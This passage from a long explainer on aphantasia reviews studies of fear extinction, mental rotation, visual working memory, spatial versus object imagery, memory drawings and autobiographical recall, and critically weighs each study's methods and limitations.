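3. **Testing whether the fear returned.** After two unannounced shocks, participants saw each real picture eight more times without further shocks.

The researchers compared people with aphantasia, defined by VVIQ scores of 23 or below, with two groups who had imagery. In the second phase, the aphantasia group and one comparison group kept their eyes closed. The other comparison group stared at a bright white screen, because earlier research had found that light disrupts imagery. Monzel's team call this simulated aphantasia.

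They planned for 30 people in each group but ended with 30 with aphantasia, 44 in the eyes-closed comparison group and 31 in the bright-screen group. Equipment problems reduced these numbers to 28, 41 and 26 for the analysis of the second phase. The table shows how much skin responses differed between the shock object and the safe one during that phase. Each figure is the average difference between the two responses divided by how much that difference varied from person to person, so zero means no difference. The last column gives the average fear participants reported across all three phases, on a scale from 0 to 100.

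| Group | Difference at the start | Difference at the end | Reported fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aphantasia | 0.59 | 0.14 | 13.8 |
| Comparison, eyes closed | 0.70 | 0.17 | 30.0 |
| Comparison, bright screen | 0.95 | below 0.01 | 26.0 |

All three groups responded more to the shock object at first but no longer did so reliably by the end. The groups did not differ significantly in how their fear faded, and a Bayes factor of 5.5 to 1 favoured no difference. After the two unannounced shocks, fear briefly returned in the sample as a whole, again with no detectable difference between the groups.

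The result for the aphantasia group alone was less certain, with a Bayes factor favouring fading by only about 2 to 1. The researchers had also planned to exclude anyone who had not clearly learned the fear or had not followed the instructions well enough, but they dropped both rules because only 16 people with aphantasia would have remained. The main findings were the same in the smaller sample, but 16 people are too few to rule out a modest difference.

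### What made the fear fade?

Monzel's team conclude that people can lose a learned fear through propositional thought alone, by thinking about its object without picturing it. Their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that the fear faded about as much in people who reported little or no imagery as in others. To show that thinking about the objects caused the fading, they would have needed another group that spent the second phase doing something else.

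Without such a group, several other causes are possible. Skin responses generally shrink over a long session, and as they approach zero, so does any difference between the responses to two objects. Participants may also have worked out that this phase involved no shocks. Just before they began imagining, they saw both pictures for 15 seconds without a shock, which could have weakened the fear. They then heard each object described ten times without a shock, and the descriptions alone may have weakened the fear, whether or not participants imagined the objects as instructed.

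The bright-screen group doesn't solve this problem. Its members were also supposed to imagine the objects, and there is little sign that the screen stopped them. Only the aphantasia group stood out in its ratings of how vivid the images were during the task. The bright-screen group did report following the instructions less well, at 78 out of 100 compared with 91 in the eyes-closed comparison group. Monzel's team suggest that the light made imagining harder, but acknowledge that people may simply have found it distracting to have their eyes open.

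### Fictional danger and real shocks

The results of the two skin-conductance studies appear to conflict. Wicken's aphantasia group had a flat response to frightening stories, but the people with aphantasia in Bonn responded when they heard about an object linked to shocks. On average, they had a measurable skin response on 6.7 of ten trials with the shock object and 5.9 of ten with the safe one. Some of these responses were probably to the recorded voice, since the safe object produced them too. But responses to the two objects clearly differed at the start, which shows that people were also reacting to the learned danger.

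The most likely explanation is that the danger was real in one study and fictional in the other. The Bonn participants had received ten shocks about an hour earlier, and the researchers had warned them that more might come. When they heard a description of the shock object, they had good reason to expect another shock, and that expectation could have made them sweat without any mental image. A reader of a frightening story knows that nothing is about to happen. A mental image may give the invented event some of the emotional force of a real one, but a reader with aphantasia would not have that image.

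If this is right, images strengthen bodily reactions to events that people don't believe are about to happen, but people can react to a threat they do expect without picturing it, because the belief itself can be a reason to be afraid. Knowing that a triangle was white, however, did not seem to affect the pupil at all, because that knowledge doesn't supply anything resembling light.

The results could also differ because the teams measured skin conductance differently. Wicken's team tracked its overall level as a story unfolded, whereas Monzel's team measured brief peaks within seven seconds of each description. A sudden voice can cause a brief peak even in someone who isn't frightened, while a story may build up fear slowly. Researchers could test the two explanations by taking both measurements while the same people read about a shock they know won't come and then about one that might.

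The Bonn results also complicate the idea that people with aphantasia have normal emotions when the danger is in front of them. Participants with aphantasia reported about half as much fear as the eyes-closed comparison group, although their skin responses were similar. The gap in reported fear was about the same in every phase, including the first, when they were looking at real pictures and receiving real shocks. A failure to picture the objects in the second phase cannot explain why they reported less fear in the first.

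Monzel and colleagues suggest that people with aphantasia may be less aware of their own arousal. They compare this with alexithymia, a difficulty in recognising and describing one's emotions. The hypothesis is reasonable, but they developed it after seeing the data. Participants rated their fear only at the end of each phase, so they had to remember how afraid they had been. People who cannot picture the earlier moments may remember them as less frightening, even if they felt as afraid as the other participants at the time.

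Because fear faded with little distress, Monzel's team suggest that imaginal exposure might work for patients with aphantasia and be easier for them to tolerate. But the participants had learned to fear a bauble or a box only that day, and the team excluded anyone who was receiving psychological treatment. Researchers still need to test in patients whether the same would happen with a long-standing phobia or a traumatic memory.

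## How do people with aphantasia solve tasks that seem to need a mental picture?

Most people work out how many windows their home has by picturing the rooms one by one and counting. People with aphantasia can answer too, and they do about as well as typical imagers on many laboratory tasks that psychologists have used for decades to test imagery, such as deciding whether two drawings show the same object from different angles.

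People whose priming scores and pupil responses show little or no sign of a mental image still succeed at tasks that others say they solve by looking at one. Phillips (2025), in *Aphantasia reimagined*, calls this the puzzle of aphantasia. These people might have images that they never experience, use some other method, or lack only a kind of image that the tasks don't need.

### Turning an object in the mind

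In 1971, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of three-dimensional block figures and asked whether they were identical or mirror images. Response times rose linearly with the angle between the figures. For example, someone who needs one second to look and answer, and who can mentally turn a figure by 60 degrees per second, would take two seconds when the figures are 60 degrees apart and three seconds when they are 120 degrees apart. According to *Different strategies do not moderate primary motor cortex involvement in mental rotation*, this pattern led to the view that people turn a mental object much as they would turn a real one.

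*Slower but more accurate mental rotation performance in aphantasia* (Kay, Keogh and Pearson, 2024) compared a large group of people with aphantasia to a group of similar age and gender on two rotation tasks. One used block figures. In the other, participants saw a human figure in various orientations and decided which of its hands held the shape that matched the background. In both tasks, people with aphantasia took longer but made fewer mistakes. Response times and errors increased with the angle of rotation in both groups.

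Extra caution could explain why one group was slower and more accurate, but not the results within each group on the block task. Typical imagers who answered faster made more mistakes, but the fastest people with aphantasia were also the most accurate. Nautilus' *When Logic Beats Imagination* (2024) adds that typical imagers gave many more quick, wrong answers, perhaps because they tried to turn the image faster than they could keep track of it.

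Typical imagers mostly said they imagined the object turning or themselves moving. People with aphantasia more often reported analytic strategies, such as using the rule that a figure with its back to you has its right hand on your right.

MX, the retired building inspector who lost his imagery after a heart procedure, seems to have used an analytic strategy too. He was as accurate as the comparison group but almost 40% slower, according to the philosophy blog post *What Is Mental Imagery Good For?*. His response times rose between 0 and 40 degrees and stayed nearly level up to 160 degrees, as the psychologist Robert Logie recounts in his lecture *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*. MX said he compared the angles by eye, which should not take much longer at 160 degrees than at 40.

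MX did seem to rotate something, however, when the task used letters. In *Spatial transformation in mental rotation tasks in aphantasia*, Zhao and colleagues (2022) recorded a brain signal that changes with the angle when people mentally rotate an object. MX's signal changed in this way for normal letters, as it did in the comparison group, but not for mirror-reversed ones. Zhao's team concluded that he could sometimes perform a spatial rotation without a picture-like image. Phillips suggests that MX may have rotated the reversed letters too, but started at such different times in each trial that the signal disappeared when the researchers averaged the trials.

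If MX did change method, he did something that typical imagers also do. The thesis *To Rotate or Not to Rotate* reports that people tended to use mental rotation on easy trials and to compare key features on hard ones, so a mental rotation score can't be a pure measure of imagery in anyone.

### Equal accuracy, sometimes at a slower pace

*Only minimal differences between individuals with congenital aphantasia and those with typical imagery* (Pounder, Jacob and colleagues, 2022) compared 20 people with lifelong aphantasia and 20 typical imagers of similar age and estimated intelligence on five tasks. Seventeen of those with aphantasia scored 16 on the VVIQ, so only three reported even faint images. The researchers told everyone not to use their hands, head or any other body part to help.

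The groups scored almost the same on the three memory tasks:

| Task | Aphantasia | Typical imagery |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising abstract patterns that are hard to name (median out of 24) | 22 | 22 |
| Recalling words from a list (average out of 12) | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| Repeating the order in which boxes changed colour (median longest sequence) | 7 | 7 |

The other two tasks required participants to change an arrangement in their heads. In one, they saw three coloured balls hanging in stockings and worked out the fewest moves needed to match a second arrangement. The groups were equally accurate, but the aphantasia group's response times rose more steeply as the problems required more moves (p = 0.023). The gap seemed to come from problems that needed five or six moves, although neither comparison remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests (p = 0.06 for each).

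The last task was mental rotation with block figures. The groups again did not differ detectably in accuracy. The difference in speed narrowly missed significance in the full sample (p = 0.07) but reached it when the analysis included only the 17 people with aphantasia who scored 16 (p = 0.03). Pounder's team suggest that severity may matter, but warn that they ran many additional tests on this subgroup. Their caution is sensible, because leaving out three people changed the result only slightly, which is weak evidence that those three differed from the rest.

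The similar accuracy scores in Pounder's study make a large impairment unlikely, but the study could have missed a modest one. With 20 people in each group, a study has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation.

### Holding a pattern in memory

Visual working memory, the ability to remember something for a few seconds after seeing it, seems to offer an even more direct test. If people remember a pattern by holding an image of it in mind, people with aphantasia should forget it sooner or remember it less precisely.

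Keogh, Wicken and Pearson (2021), in *Visual working memory in aphantasia*, found no difference between people with aphantasia and a comparison group in how much they could hold in visual, spatial or number memory. In a task that involved remembering the tilt of a grating, people with aphantasia were less likely to say they had tried to imagine the pattern while they waited. The comparison group, like most people, remembered vertical and horizontal lines better than slanted ones, but people with aphantasia remembered both about equally well.

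Phillips accepts that the participants with aphantasia probably used a non-visual method, such as labelling an angle "two o'clock". Neighbouring hours on a clock face are 30 degrees apart, so someone who remembered only the nearest hour would be off by 7.5 degrees on average and 15 at most. That would be accurate enough for many tests. But labels don't fully explain the missing bias, because "vertical" and "horizontal" are the easiest labels to use.

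Participants in these tasks saw each pattern for at least a second, which gave them time to label it. Knight and colleagues (2022), in *Memory without Imagery*, tried to prevent labelling. They showed a grating for a quarter of a second, covered it with another pattern to cut short any lingering impression, and asked for its tilt nine seconds later. On half the trials, participants also had to memorise a sequence of dots in a grid during the delay. People who scored 16 on the VVIQ did not differ significantly from the comparison group.

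Phillips considers this strong evidence that they used some kind of imagery, because the design was meant to block other methods. Knight's team are less certain and list non-visual memory strategies among the possible explanations. A quarter of a second may be enough to notice that a line leans slightly to the right. *Aphantasia and visual working memory* (Knight, Milton and Zeman, 2026) again found no direct evidence of an impairment.

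People with aphantasia may do worse when a task requires great precision. In *Visual working memory performance in aphantasia*, Jacobs, Schwarzkopf and Silvanto (2018) tested one woman with aphantasia, who did worse than the comparison group only on the trials that required the most precise memory. She did as well as the group on a similar task that was supposed to require imagery. One person's results can't show a general pattern, but Jin and colleagues also cite studies in which people with aphantasia did worse when they had to remember small visual differences. A rough label would not be precise enough for such tasks, but a crude spatial image wouldn't be either.

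### Labels, rules and imagined movements

These studies suggest several ways to solve such tasks without a detailed mental picture. A person can put what they see into words, as in the clock example, or apply a rule about which parts should match, as Kay's participants reported doing. They can also imagine a movement, such as gripping a block figure and turning it by hand. Pounder's ban on gestures would not have prevented this, since imagined movements are invisible.

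Phillips describes a study by Reeder and colleagues (2024) in which people compared the tilts of two gratings shown four seconds apart. Those with aphantasia mostly said they had remembered where on the screen a stripe ended, or had imagined tracing the stripe with a finger or their eyes. Neither method requires picturing the stripes, but both involve more than words and might count as spatial imagery.

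Reports of this kind are useful clues to method, but people can't accurately observe all the processes they use. This is partly why Pounder's team chose not to ask participants how they had solved each task. People with aphantasia may also be reluctant to describe anything as "imagining". Two participants who go through the same steps could therefore describe them differently, one as turning the figure and the other as working out where its parts would go.

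### Phillips's case for spared spatial imagery

Phillips, who has visual aphantasia himself, thinks that most people diagnosed with aphantasia succeed at these tasks because they lack object imagery but still have spatial imagery. He builds on a 2019 proposal by Olesya Blazhenkova and Ekaterina Pechenkova.

Phillips distinguishes object imagery from spatial imagery by which senses can perceive a feature. Object imagery covers features that only vision reveals, such as colour, brightness and gloss, and the way a shape looks from one viewpoint. Spatial imagery covers locations, directions and shapes in a form that more than one sense could supply. A person can learn a cube's shape by looking at it or holding it, but can learn its colour only by looking. Phillips also counts imagined touch and movement as spatial imagery for this purpose, because the VVIQ has no questions about either.

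On this view, the standard tasks were never good tests of object imagery. Participants can remember the order of the boxes by joining them with imaginary lines, and can solve the stocking puzzle by tracking where each ball has to go without picturing its colour. A bare outline of a block figure is enough for rotation, and visual detail may even get in the way. Phillips cites a finding that inconsistent colouring impaired rotation in people with low spatial ability. People blind from birth can also do mental rotation tasks, presumably by imagining touch or movement.

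Evidence from brain injury supports the distinction between spatial and object imagery. In 1985, Levine and colleagues described one patient who had excellent spatial imagery but could not properly imagine colours, faces or animals, and another who had the reverse problem. Experiments in which people do two tasks at once also support the distinction. Tracking the position of a sound while blindfolded disrupts spatial imagery, whereas a visual task with no spatial element disrupts object imagery.

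The account also explains why the VVIQ would miss spatial imagery. Someone might have a sense of where the sun sits above the horizon without imagining any light or colour. If asked how vivid the sunrise looks, that person could reasonably choose "no image at all".

Other questionnaires measure spatial imagery separately, with items about rotating three-dimensional figures or having schematic images. People with aphantasia score at least as high as typical imagers on these items. Phillips also cites Dean and Morris (2003), who found that people's performance on mental rotation was predicted not by their VVIQ scores but by their answers to questions about the shapes in the test, such as how easily they could imagine one rotating.

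The physical measures also fit this explanation. If people with aphantasia cannot imagine colour or brightness, trying to imagine red or green stripes should produce no priming, and trying to imagine a white triangle should not make their pupils respond.

However, the questionnaire evidence is weaker than it looks. A person might agree that they can easily imagine and rotate a figure because they know they are good at such puzzles, even if they solve them by rules. Phillips also defines spatial imagery very broadly, including abstract layouts, imagined touch and imagined movement. Unless researchers specify in advance which of these a person uses, almost any success on a spatial task could count as evidence of spatial imagery.

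### Questions about colour, texture and other details

Tasks about how things look or feel are a better test, because knowing where something is doesn't help someone decide which of two vegetables is darker.

Liu and Bartolomeo (2023), in *Probing the unimaginable*, compared 44 people who reported no or almost no visual imagery with 42 typical imagers and 31 people with unusually vivid imagery. Their online test covered shapes, colours, written words, faces and spatial relationships. Participants heard the names of two things, such as a beaver and a fox, then a word such as "long", and decided which of the two the word suited better.

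People with aphantasia were about as accurate as the other participants but answered more slowly in every category except spatial relationships. At first sight, this fits Phillips's view, because they were slower where object imagery might help and no slower where spatial imagery was enough.

Phillips says that spatial imagery can answer most of the questions, since they used words such as "long", "round", "high" and "left". But if people with aphantasia used intact spatial imagery to compare a beaver with a fox, it is unclear why they took longer. They were also slower on a version of the test in which they could see the items, so at least some of the delay was unrelated to forming an image.

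Phillips suggests that people answered the colour questions using stored knowledge rather than spatial imagery. The questions were about familiar foods, and a person can know that a courgette is darker than a cauliflower without picturing either. This is plausible, but stored knowledge could also explain the answer about the fox and the beaver. If it does, the test gives little reason to think that anyone used spatial imagery. Liu and Bartolomeo prefer the explanation that people with aphantasia have the necessary images but don't experience them.

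In *Multimodal mental comparisons in those with and without aphantasia*, Suggate, Milton and Tree (2026) asked similar questions about sight, sound and touch, such as whether a train is louder than a car or dough is stickier than soup. They chose comparisons that few people would have memorised as facts. The 48 people with aphantasia were generally slower but more accurate than the 95 people in the comparison group. When the researchers combined speed and accuracy into one score, the aphantasia group did better on the questions about touch.

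Spatial imagery probably doesn't explain this result, because stickiness isn't a spatial property. People with aphantasia may have relied on general knowledge about materials, or some may still have had tactile imagery. Education might also account for some of the advantage, since about 40% of the aphantasia group had a postgraduate qualification, compared with 18% of the comparison group.

Correct answers to questions about familiar objects can't show that someone formed an image, even when response times depend on the objects' physical size. In 1973, the psychologist Robert Moyer found that students decided faster which of two animals was larger when the sizes differed more. This would be expected if they compared mental pictures, but also if they only knew roughly how large each animal is, because a giraffe and a beetle are easier to tell apart by size than two animals of similar size.

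Visual search may be a better test of object imagery because participants don't know where the target is. Phillips describes an experiment by Monzel and colleagues in which people imagined an object before looking for a picture of it. Imagining the object helped people with aphantasia less than it helped the comparison group. A general tendency to answer slowly would not explain the smaller benefit, since it would slow searches both with and without a useful image. In a second study, people with aphantasia took longer to find hidden objects in crowded scenes like those in the *Where's Wally?* books.

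These results support the first half of Phillips's account, that object imagery is missing. *Are there unconscious visual images in aphantasia?* (Purkart, Delem and colleagues, 2025), a priming study, raises doubts about the second half. Participants learned to associate red with horizontal stripes and blue with vertical ones. In one task, they saw a letter indicating which pattern to imagine, and three seconds later they pressed a key to report whether a new pattern was horizontal or vertical. The new pattern matched the imagined one on half the trials, and half the new patterns were black, so participants often couldn't use colour to judge the orientation.

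The 62 people in the comparison group answered faster when the patterns matched, but the 89 people with aphantasia did not. Missing colour imagery can't easily explain this difference, because participants judged orientation, which Phillips treats as a spatial feature when he discusses working memory. The low-imagery group in the Budapest rivalry study similarly gained nothing from trying to picture a direction of movement.

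Phillips could reply that an abstract sense of tilt is enough to remember a line but too unlike vision to help people see one faster. If so, spared spatial imagery is much less like perception than the word "imagery" suggests. Purkart's team raise a simpler possibility about earlier experiments, which also came up with the pupil study, that people who believe they cannot form an image may not fully try.

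### How to tell which method someone used

Accuracy alone can't show how someone solved a task, because different methods can lead to the same answer. Two people may both work out that 25 times 16 is 400, one by long multiplication and the other by noticing that 25 is a quarter of 100. To distinguish the methods, a researcher would have to look at how long each person took, which sums they found hard and what kinds of mistakes they made.

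In mental rotation tasks, how much response time increases with angle gives some evidence of the strategy a person is using. If it barely increases, as with MX, that is good evidence that the person is not turning the object step by step. A larger increase is harder to interpret, because both of Kay's groups showed one although they reported different strategies. Comparing features may also take longer when two drawings are far apart in angle, because it is harder to tell which parts correspond.

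If people with aphantasia rotated an object in the same way as others but more slowly, the gap in response time between the groups should widen as the angle increased. Pounder's team found no sign of this (p = 0.60). Any extra time their aphantasia group needed therefore seems to have gone into something other than rotation, such as studying the figures or checking the answer. However, they used only three angles, which is few for comparing how response time changes with angle in each group.

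A similar argument predates research on aphantasia. *Aphantasia*, by Keogh, Pearson and Zeman, describes experiments from the 1970s in which Stephen Kosslyn asked people to imagine a map and answer questions about its landmarks. People took longer when the landmarks were further apart, as if they were scanning across a picture. Critics such as Zenon Pylyshyn argued that people could do the tasks without anything picture-like, and each side found ways to explain the other's results.

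Researchers can learn more about which method someone uses by adding a second task that interferes with one method more than another. The table shows how this might work for mental rotation.

| Possible method | What the person does | What should interfere most |
|---|---|---|
| Object imagery | Turns a detailed picture of the figure | A bright background |
| Spatial imagery | Turns a bare layout of the figure | Tracking the position of a sound |
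| Imagined movement | Imagines turning the figure by hand | Making a different hand movement |
| Verbal labels or rules | Describes the parts and checks whether they match | Repeating a word aloud |

These predictions overlap, since a hand movement can also disrupt spatial imagery and some rules need no words. But the approach was still informative when MX took a test of remembering positions in a grid. He did worse while repeating the word "the" aloud, but not while tapping a pattern. Most people show the opposite effects, so he was probably using words where they would use spatial imagery. This is a problem for any version of Phillips's account that applies to everyone with aphantasia, although Phillips accepts that people sometimes use verbal strategies.

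Keogh and Pearson, in *Mental Imagery and Visual Working Memory*, used background light in a similar way. The light disrupted visual working memory in people with strong imagery but had no effect on those with weak imagery, who still performed above chance. Those with weak imagery were probably not relying on a picture-like image. They could have been using words, rules or a schematic spatial image, but the experiment doesn't show which. To find out, researchers would need to test the same people with several kinds of interference, preferably during tasks that everyone finds moderately difficult. On easy tasks, participants may have enough spare capacity to cope with the interference or switch to another method.

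### More than one profile

People with aphantasia may not all solve these tasks in the same way. Jin and colleagues found three patterns in the research on object and spatial imagery. In several studies, people with aphantasia had weak object imagery and ordinary spatial imagery. In others their spatial imagery was better than average, and in a few both kinds were poor. The first two patterns fit Phillips's account, and the third suggests that some people have a broader loss.

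The opposite profile may exist too, with good object imagery and little or no spatial imagery. Palermo and colleagues (2022) used a questionnaire that measures the two separately. Of 434 people, 3.1% had very low scores for object imagery, 3.5% had very low scores for spatial imagery, and one person had both. If the two deficits were unrelated, there would be about a 40% chance of finding at least one person with both in a sample this size. The result is therefore consistent with largely separate deficits, though the numbers are too small to rule out a moderate link.

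Someone with only the spatial deficit might picture a sunrise vividly and score normally on the VVIQ, so most aphantasia studies would not include them. Using the VVIQ to select participants may therefore have made intact spatial imagery look more typical of imagery loss than it is.

Even people with the lowest VVIQ score, 16, differ from one another. In a survey by Zeman's group, about 30% of them said they sometimes had brief flashes of imagery, and nearly 10% were unsure. When asked to count the windows in their homes, they were more likely than people with slightly higher scores to use a method other than visualising.

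Phillips compares aphantasia to agnosia, a group of recognition disorders in which one person may be unable to recognise faces and another may be unable to recognise objects. He expects researchers to find similarly specific losses of imagery, perhaps for faces, letters or movement. If so, an average for an aphantasia group could combine people who rotate a schematic shape with others who apply rules, and describe neither well. The distinction between objects and layout also matters outside these puzzles, for example when people draw a room from memory.

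## How do people with aphantasia remember the past and plan ahead?

Episodic memory is memory of particular events in a person's life, such as their wedding. It differs from semantic memory, which covers general facts, such as what usually happens at weddings. Episodic future thinking means imagining a particular event that might happen, such as next month's job interview.

Psychologists have long thought that people rely on imagery to remember the past and plan ahead. Most people who think back to their wedding see some of it again, and Monzel and colleagues note in their 2024 study of personal memory that such vivid re-experiencing has become a hallmark of episodic memory. According to one theory, people build future scenes by recombining pieces of past ones. If those pieces are mostly visual, someone who cannot form images should have trouble with both remembering and planning.

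People with aphantasia often describe trouble remembering past events and imagining future ones. One person quoted in *The role of subjective interoception in autobiographical deficits in aphantasia* had "almost no memory of past events", including their wedding and the births of their children. In *A cognitive profile of multi-sensory imagery, memory and dreaming in aphantasia* (Dawes, Keogh and colleagues, 2020), people with aphantasia rated their own ability to remember events much lower than a comparison group did (an effect size of r = 0.58, where 0.5 counts as large). They also rated themselves much lower on imagining future events (0.63), but the gap was smaller for remembering facts (0.27).

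But people may rate a memory as poor simply because they cannot picture it, so researchers have to test them to find out what they remember.

### Drawing rooms from memory

In *Quantifying Aphantasia through drawing*, Bainbridge, Pounder and colleagues (2020) ran an online experiment with 61 people with aphantasia, who averaged 16.9 on the VVIQ, and 52 typical imagers. Everyone studied photographs of a kitchen, a bedroom and a living room for ten seconds each, without knowing what task would follow. The kitchen had no fridge or stove but did have a ceramic chef and zebra-print chairs, so participants would not have scored well by drawing a standard kitchen.

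Participants then drew each room from memory with a computer mouse. They could use colour, write labels and take as long as they liked. After a recognition test, they copied the same photographs while looking at them, which showed how well each person could draw. Nearly 2,800 other people scored the drawings online without knowing that the study was about aphantasia.

| Measure | Aphantasia | Typical imagery |
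|---|---|---|
| Objects in each drawing from memory | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| Objects in each copy | 20.1 | 18.0 |
| Memory drawings with any colour | 21.6% | 38.2% |
| Memory drawings with written words | 29.6% | 16.0% |
| Memory drawings with an object not in the photograph | 3 of 176 | 14 of 152 |
| Average error in placing an object (horizontal, vertical) | 64 and 65 pixels | 61 and 69 pixels |
| Studied photographs recognised | 97% | 96% |

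When drawing from memory, people with aphantasia drew significantly fewer objects, used less colour and wrote more words than the comparison group. The groups did not differ significantly in their copies, in where they placed objects or in how many photographs they recognised. But the recognition test was very easy, because participants only had to tell three rooms they had studied from three new ones.

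People with aphantasia copied at least as many objects as typical imagers did, so poor drawing cannot explain the objects missing from their memory drawings. They may have tried less hard to remember because they expected to fail. They spent 71 seconds on each memory drawing, compared with 119 seconds for typical imagers, but the two groups spent about the same time on the copies.

When people with aphantasia did remember an object, their drawing of it was not obviously cruder. Scorers judged whether descriptions of an object's shape, material or style fitted the drawing, and about 42% of the descriptions fitted in both groups. Bainbridge's team suspect that the drawings were too rough for this comparison to be very informative.

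The team conclude that people with aphantasia have impaired memory for objects but not for space, which fits Phillips's proposal that they keep spatial imagery. But the participants with aphantasia could have placed the objects as accurately as they did without a spatial image, by remembering labels such as "top left". The photographs were 500 pixels across. A person who divided each one into a three-by-three grid, remembered only which square an object was in and drew it in the middle of that square would be off by about 42 pixels on average both horizontally and vertically. Both groups made larger errors than this.

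Some participants said they had relied on words. One had to remember "a list of objects rather than the picture", and another described the photographs to themselves and could remember only seven to nine details. People's ratings of their own spatial imagery did not predict how accurately they placed objects.

The two groups also made different mistakes. Typical imagers sometimes added objects that suited the room but weren't there, such as a piano in the living room. The aphantasia group added three false objects, all of which came from one of the other photographs. People who rebuild a scene as a picture may fill gaps with whatever usually belongs there, while people who remember a list may leave the gaps empty. *Real-world implications of aphantasia* describes a similar pattern in eyewitnesses with aphantasia, whose accounts were less complete than those of typical imagers but no less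 accurate.

### Counting the details in a personal memory

Researchers rarely have a record of the event to compare with a person's memory, so they count the details the person gives. The standard method is the Autobiographical Interview, which separates internal details, those that belong to the event, from external ones. For example, someone recalling a wedding might say that it was raining when they reached the church, that their shoes were soaked, that they felt nervous, and that weddings cost too much. The rain, the church, the wet shoes and the nerves are internal details, but the complaint about cost is external because it is about weddings in general.

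In the Bonn study, Monzel and colleagues asked people to recall five events from different periods of their lives. Participants first spoke freely, then answered questions about when and where each event happened, what they had perceived and how they had felt. Two raters scored the transcripts without being told who had aphantasia, although some participants may have revealed it by saying that they could not picture the event.

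Based on the published averages, people with aphantasia gave about 32 internal details and typical imagers gave about 56. Both groups gave about 21 external details. The difference in internal details was 1.8 standard deviations, which would put the average person with aphantasia below about 96% of typical imagers. People with aphantasia gave fewer details about what they had seen or otherwise sensed, and also about when and where the event took place, what happened and what they felt. The raters also judged their memories less rich and less confident.

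These differences are very large, but the study had only about 15 people in each group, and small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate its size.

In *Memories with a blind mind*, Dawes, Keogh and colleagues (2022) used a version of the same interview for both past events and imagined future ones. They tested about 30 people with aphantasia and 30 without it, according to The Medical Republic's *‘Mind blindness’ blurs the past and future*. The aphantasia group gave significantly fewer details about the past, and the gap was wider for the future. But aphantasia affected fewer kinds of detail than in the Bonn study. People with aphantasia gave less visual detail but no less detail about time, place or emotion, according to Scimex's *Revisiting the past and imagining the future is harder*.

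*Missing images*, a review of personal memory in aphantasia and blindness, favours the view that people with aphantasia lose details of time, place and emotion as well as visual detail, but it cites only one study for the non-visual losses. The Bonn interviewers' direct questions could explain some of the disagreement. If asked what time of day an event happened, a typical imager might work it out from the light in the remembered scene, while a person with aphantasia would have to know the answer already. The evidence for a loss of visual detail is stronger because both teams found it.

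Neither team's count shows whether the details were true. If typical imagers add objects such as pianos to their memories of rooms they saw a few minutes ago, they may also add false details to memories of childhood birthdays, which would raise their interview scores. People with aphantasia may also just be less inclined to mention how things looked. Researchers could check this by asking the same participants to describe a photograph in front of them, much as Bainbridge and colleagues asked theirs to copy one.

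### What the brain does during remembering

Monzel and colleagues also scanned the brains of 14 people with aphantasia and 16 typical imagers while they recalled events in response to cues such as "a party" and, for comparison, while they did sums. Both groups found a memory in a little over three seconds. Typical imagers called the memory vivid on 86% of trials, compared with 20% for people with aphantasia.

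The groups also differed in the hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain that people need to recall events in detail. Its activity was higher during remembering than during sums, but this increase was smaller in people with aphantasia than in typical imagers. The aphantasia group had higher activity in visual areas at the back of the brain.

In typical imagers, activity in the left visual cortex tended to fall as activity in the right hippocampus rose, but people with aphantasia showed almost no such link. Monzel's team suggest that the hippocampus normally reduces irrelevant activity in the visual cortex, so that the faint signal of a remembered scene stands out. In aphantasia, this irrelevant activity may remain too strong for the signal to be detected.

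This account is plausible, but the scans were too slow to show whether the hippocampus was influencing the visual cortex or the other way round. The hippocampus may also have been less active because these participants were recalling less. The team had predicted lower hippocampal activity, which makes a chance result less likely, but the statistical evidence was modest, with p-values between 0.025 and 0.047 for the four parts of the hippocampus.

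Their measurements of the link between the hippocampus and the visual cortex while participants rested are harder to explain. Among typical imagers, those with a stronger link said they could visualise their memories better (a correlation of 0.65), but among people with aphantasia the relationship was reversed (−0.57). With groups this small, one or both correlations could be misleading.

Like people with aphantasia, people with a damaged hippocampus recall few details of their lives, but they also cannot imagine the layout of an invented scene. The Bonn participants with aphantasia said they had no particular trouble finding their way around. One said she could "put my consciousness in my kitchen" and feel everything around her without a visual image. Monzel's team therefore expects people with aphantasia to construct the layout of a scene almost as well as other people, but did not test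 this.

### Knowing, picturing and reliving

A person can remember their wedding in three ways: by knowing facts about it, such as that it was in June; by recalling sensory details, such as the colour of the flowers; and by reliving it, feeling for a moment that they are back at the ceremony. A person can lose one of these kinds of memory without losing the others.

Memory for general facts seems largely unaffected. The groups in the Bonn study recalled similar numbers of these facts, and the difference in ratings in Dawes's 2020 study was small. For facts about a particular event, such as when and where it happened, the Bonn study found poorer recall in people with aphantasia, but Dawes's 2022 study did not. Both interview studies found that they recalled less sensory detail, and the missing colour in their drawings is consistent with this.

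People with aphantasia also seem to relive the past less, though researchers have to rely on self-reports. One person told Digard and colleagues that their past felt as if it "has not really existed", apart from what they could put into words. Watching a video of an event from their own life was like living through it for the first time, and the memory disappeared again when the video ended. People with severely deficient autobiographical memory, a lifelong condition, cannot relive their past. It can occur together with aphantasia, but *Invisible variations* notes that nobody has established how often.

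People who lack mental images don't always report a poor memory. Of the 52 people in Digard's study, 48 scored at or near the very bottom of the VVIQ, yet 24 called their memory for their own life good, while 25 called it poor and three were unsure. One thought they remembered so many events because they could not visualise. These people may have meant different things by a good memory, since someone who knows a great deal about their past but never relives it could reasonably call their memory good or poor.

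If imagery alone explained how vividly people relive the past, people with equally little imagery should have similar memories. *The role of subjective interoception* explores another possible influence, the ability to sense the body's internal state. People with aphantasia report less of this ability, and a memory formed with little awareness of a racing heart or a tight stomach may contain less to relive. This would fit the low fear ratings in the Bonn conditioning study.

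Many of the people who wrote to Digard and colleagues said they lived in the present. Some were glad of this because they did not dwell on the past, found it easier to move on and believed having no images had protected them from traumatic memories. Others were sad that they could not picture people who had died. One person with anxiety and depression could see happy moments, such as the births of their children, only in photographs and videos.

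The same person reported no traumatic events in their life but said their therapist and psychiatrist would disagree. A bad experience may still affect someone who cannot relive it, and Digard's team warn that aphantasia could hide mental illness. For example, doctors look for flashbacks when they diagnose post-traumatic stress disorder, but a person without images might have the disorder in another form. These accounts come from people who chose to write to researchers, so they cannot show how common these experiences are.

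### Imagining an event that has not happened

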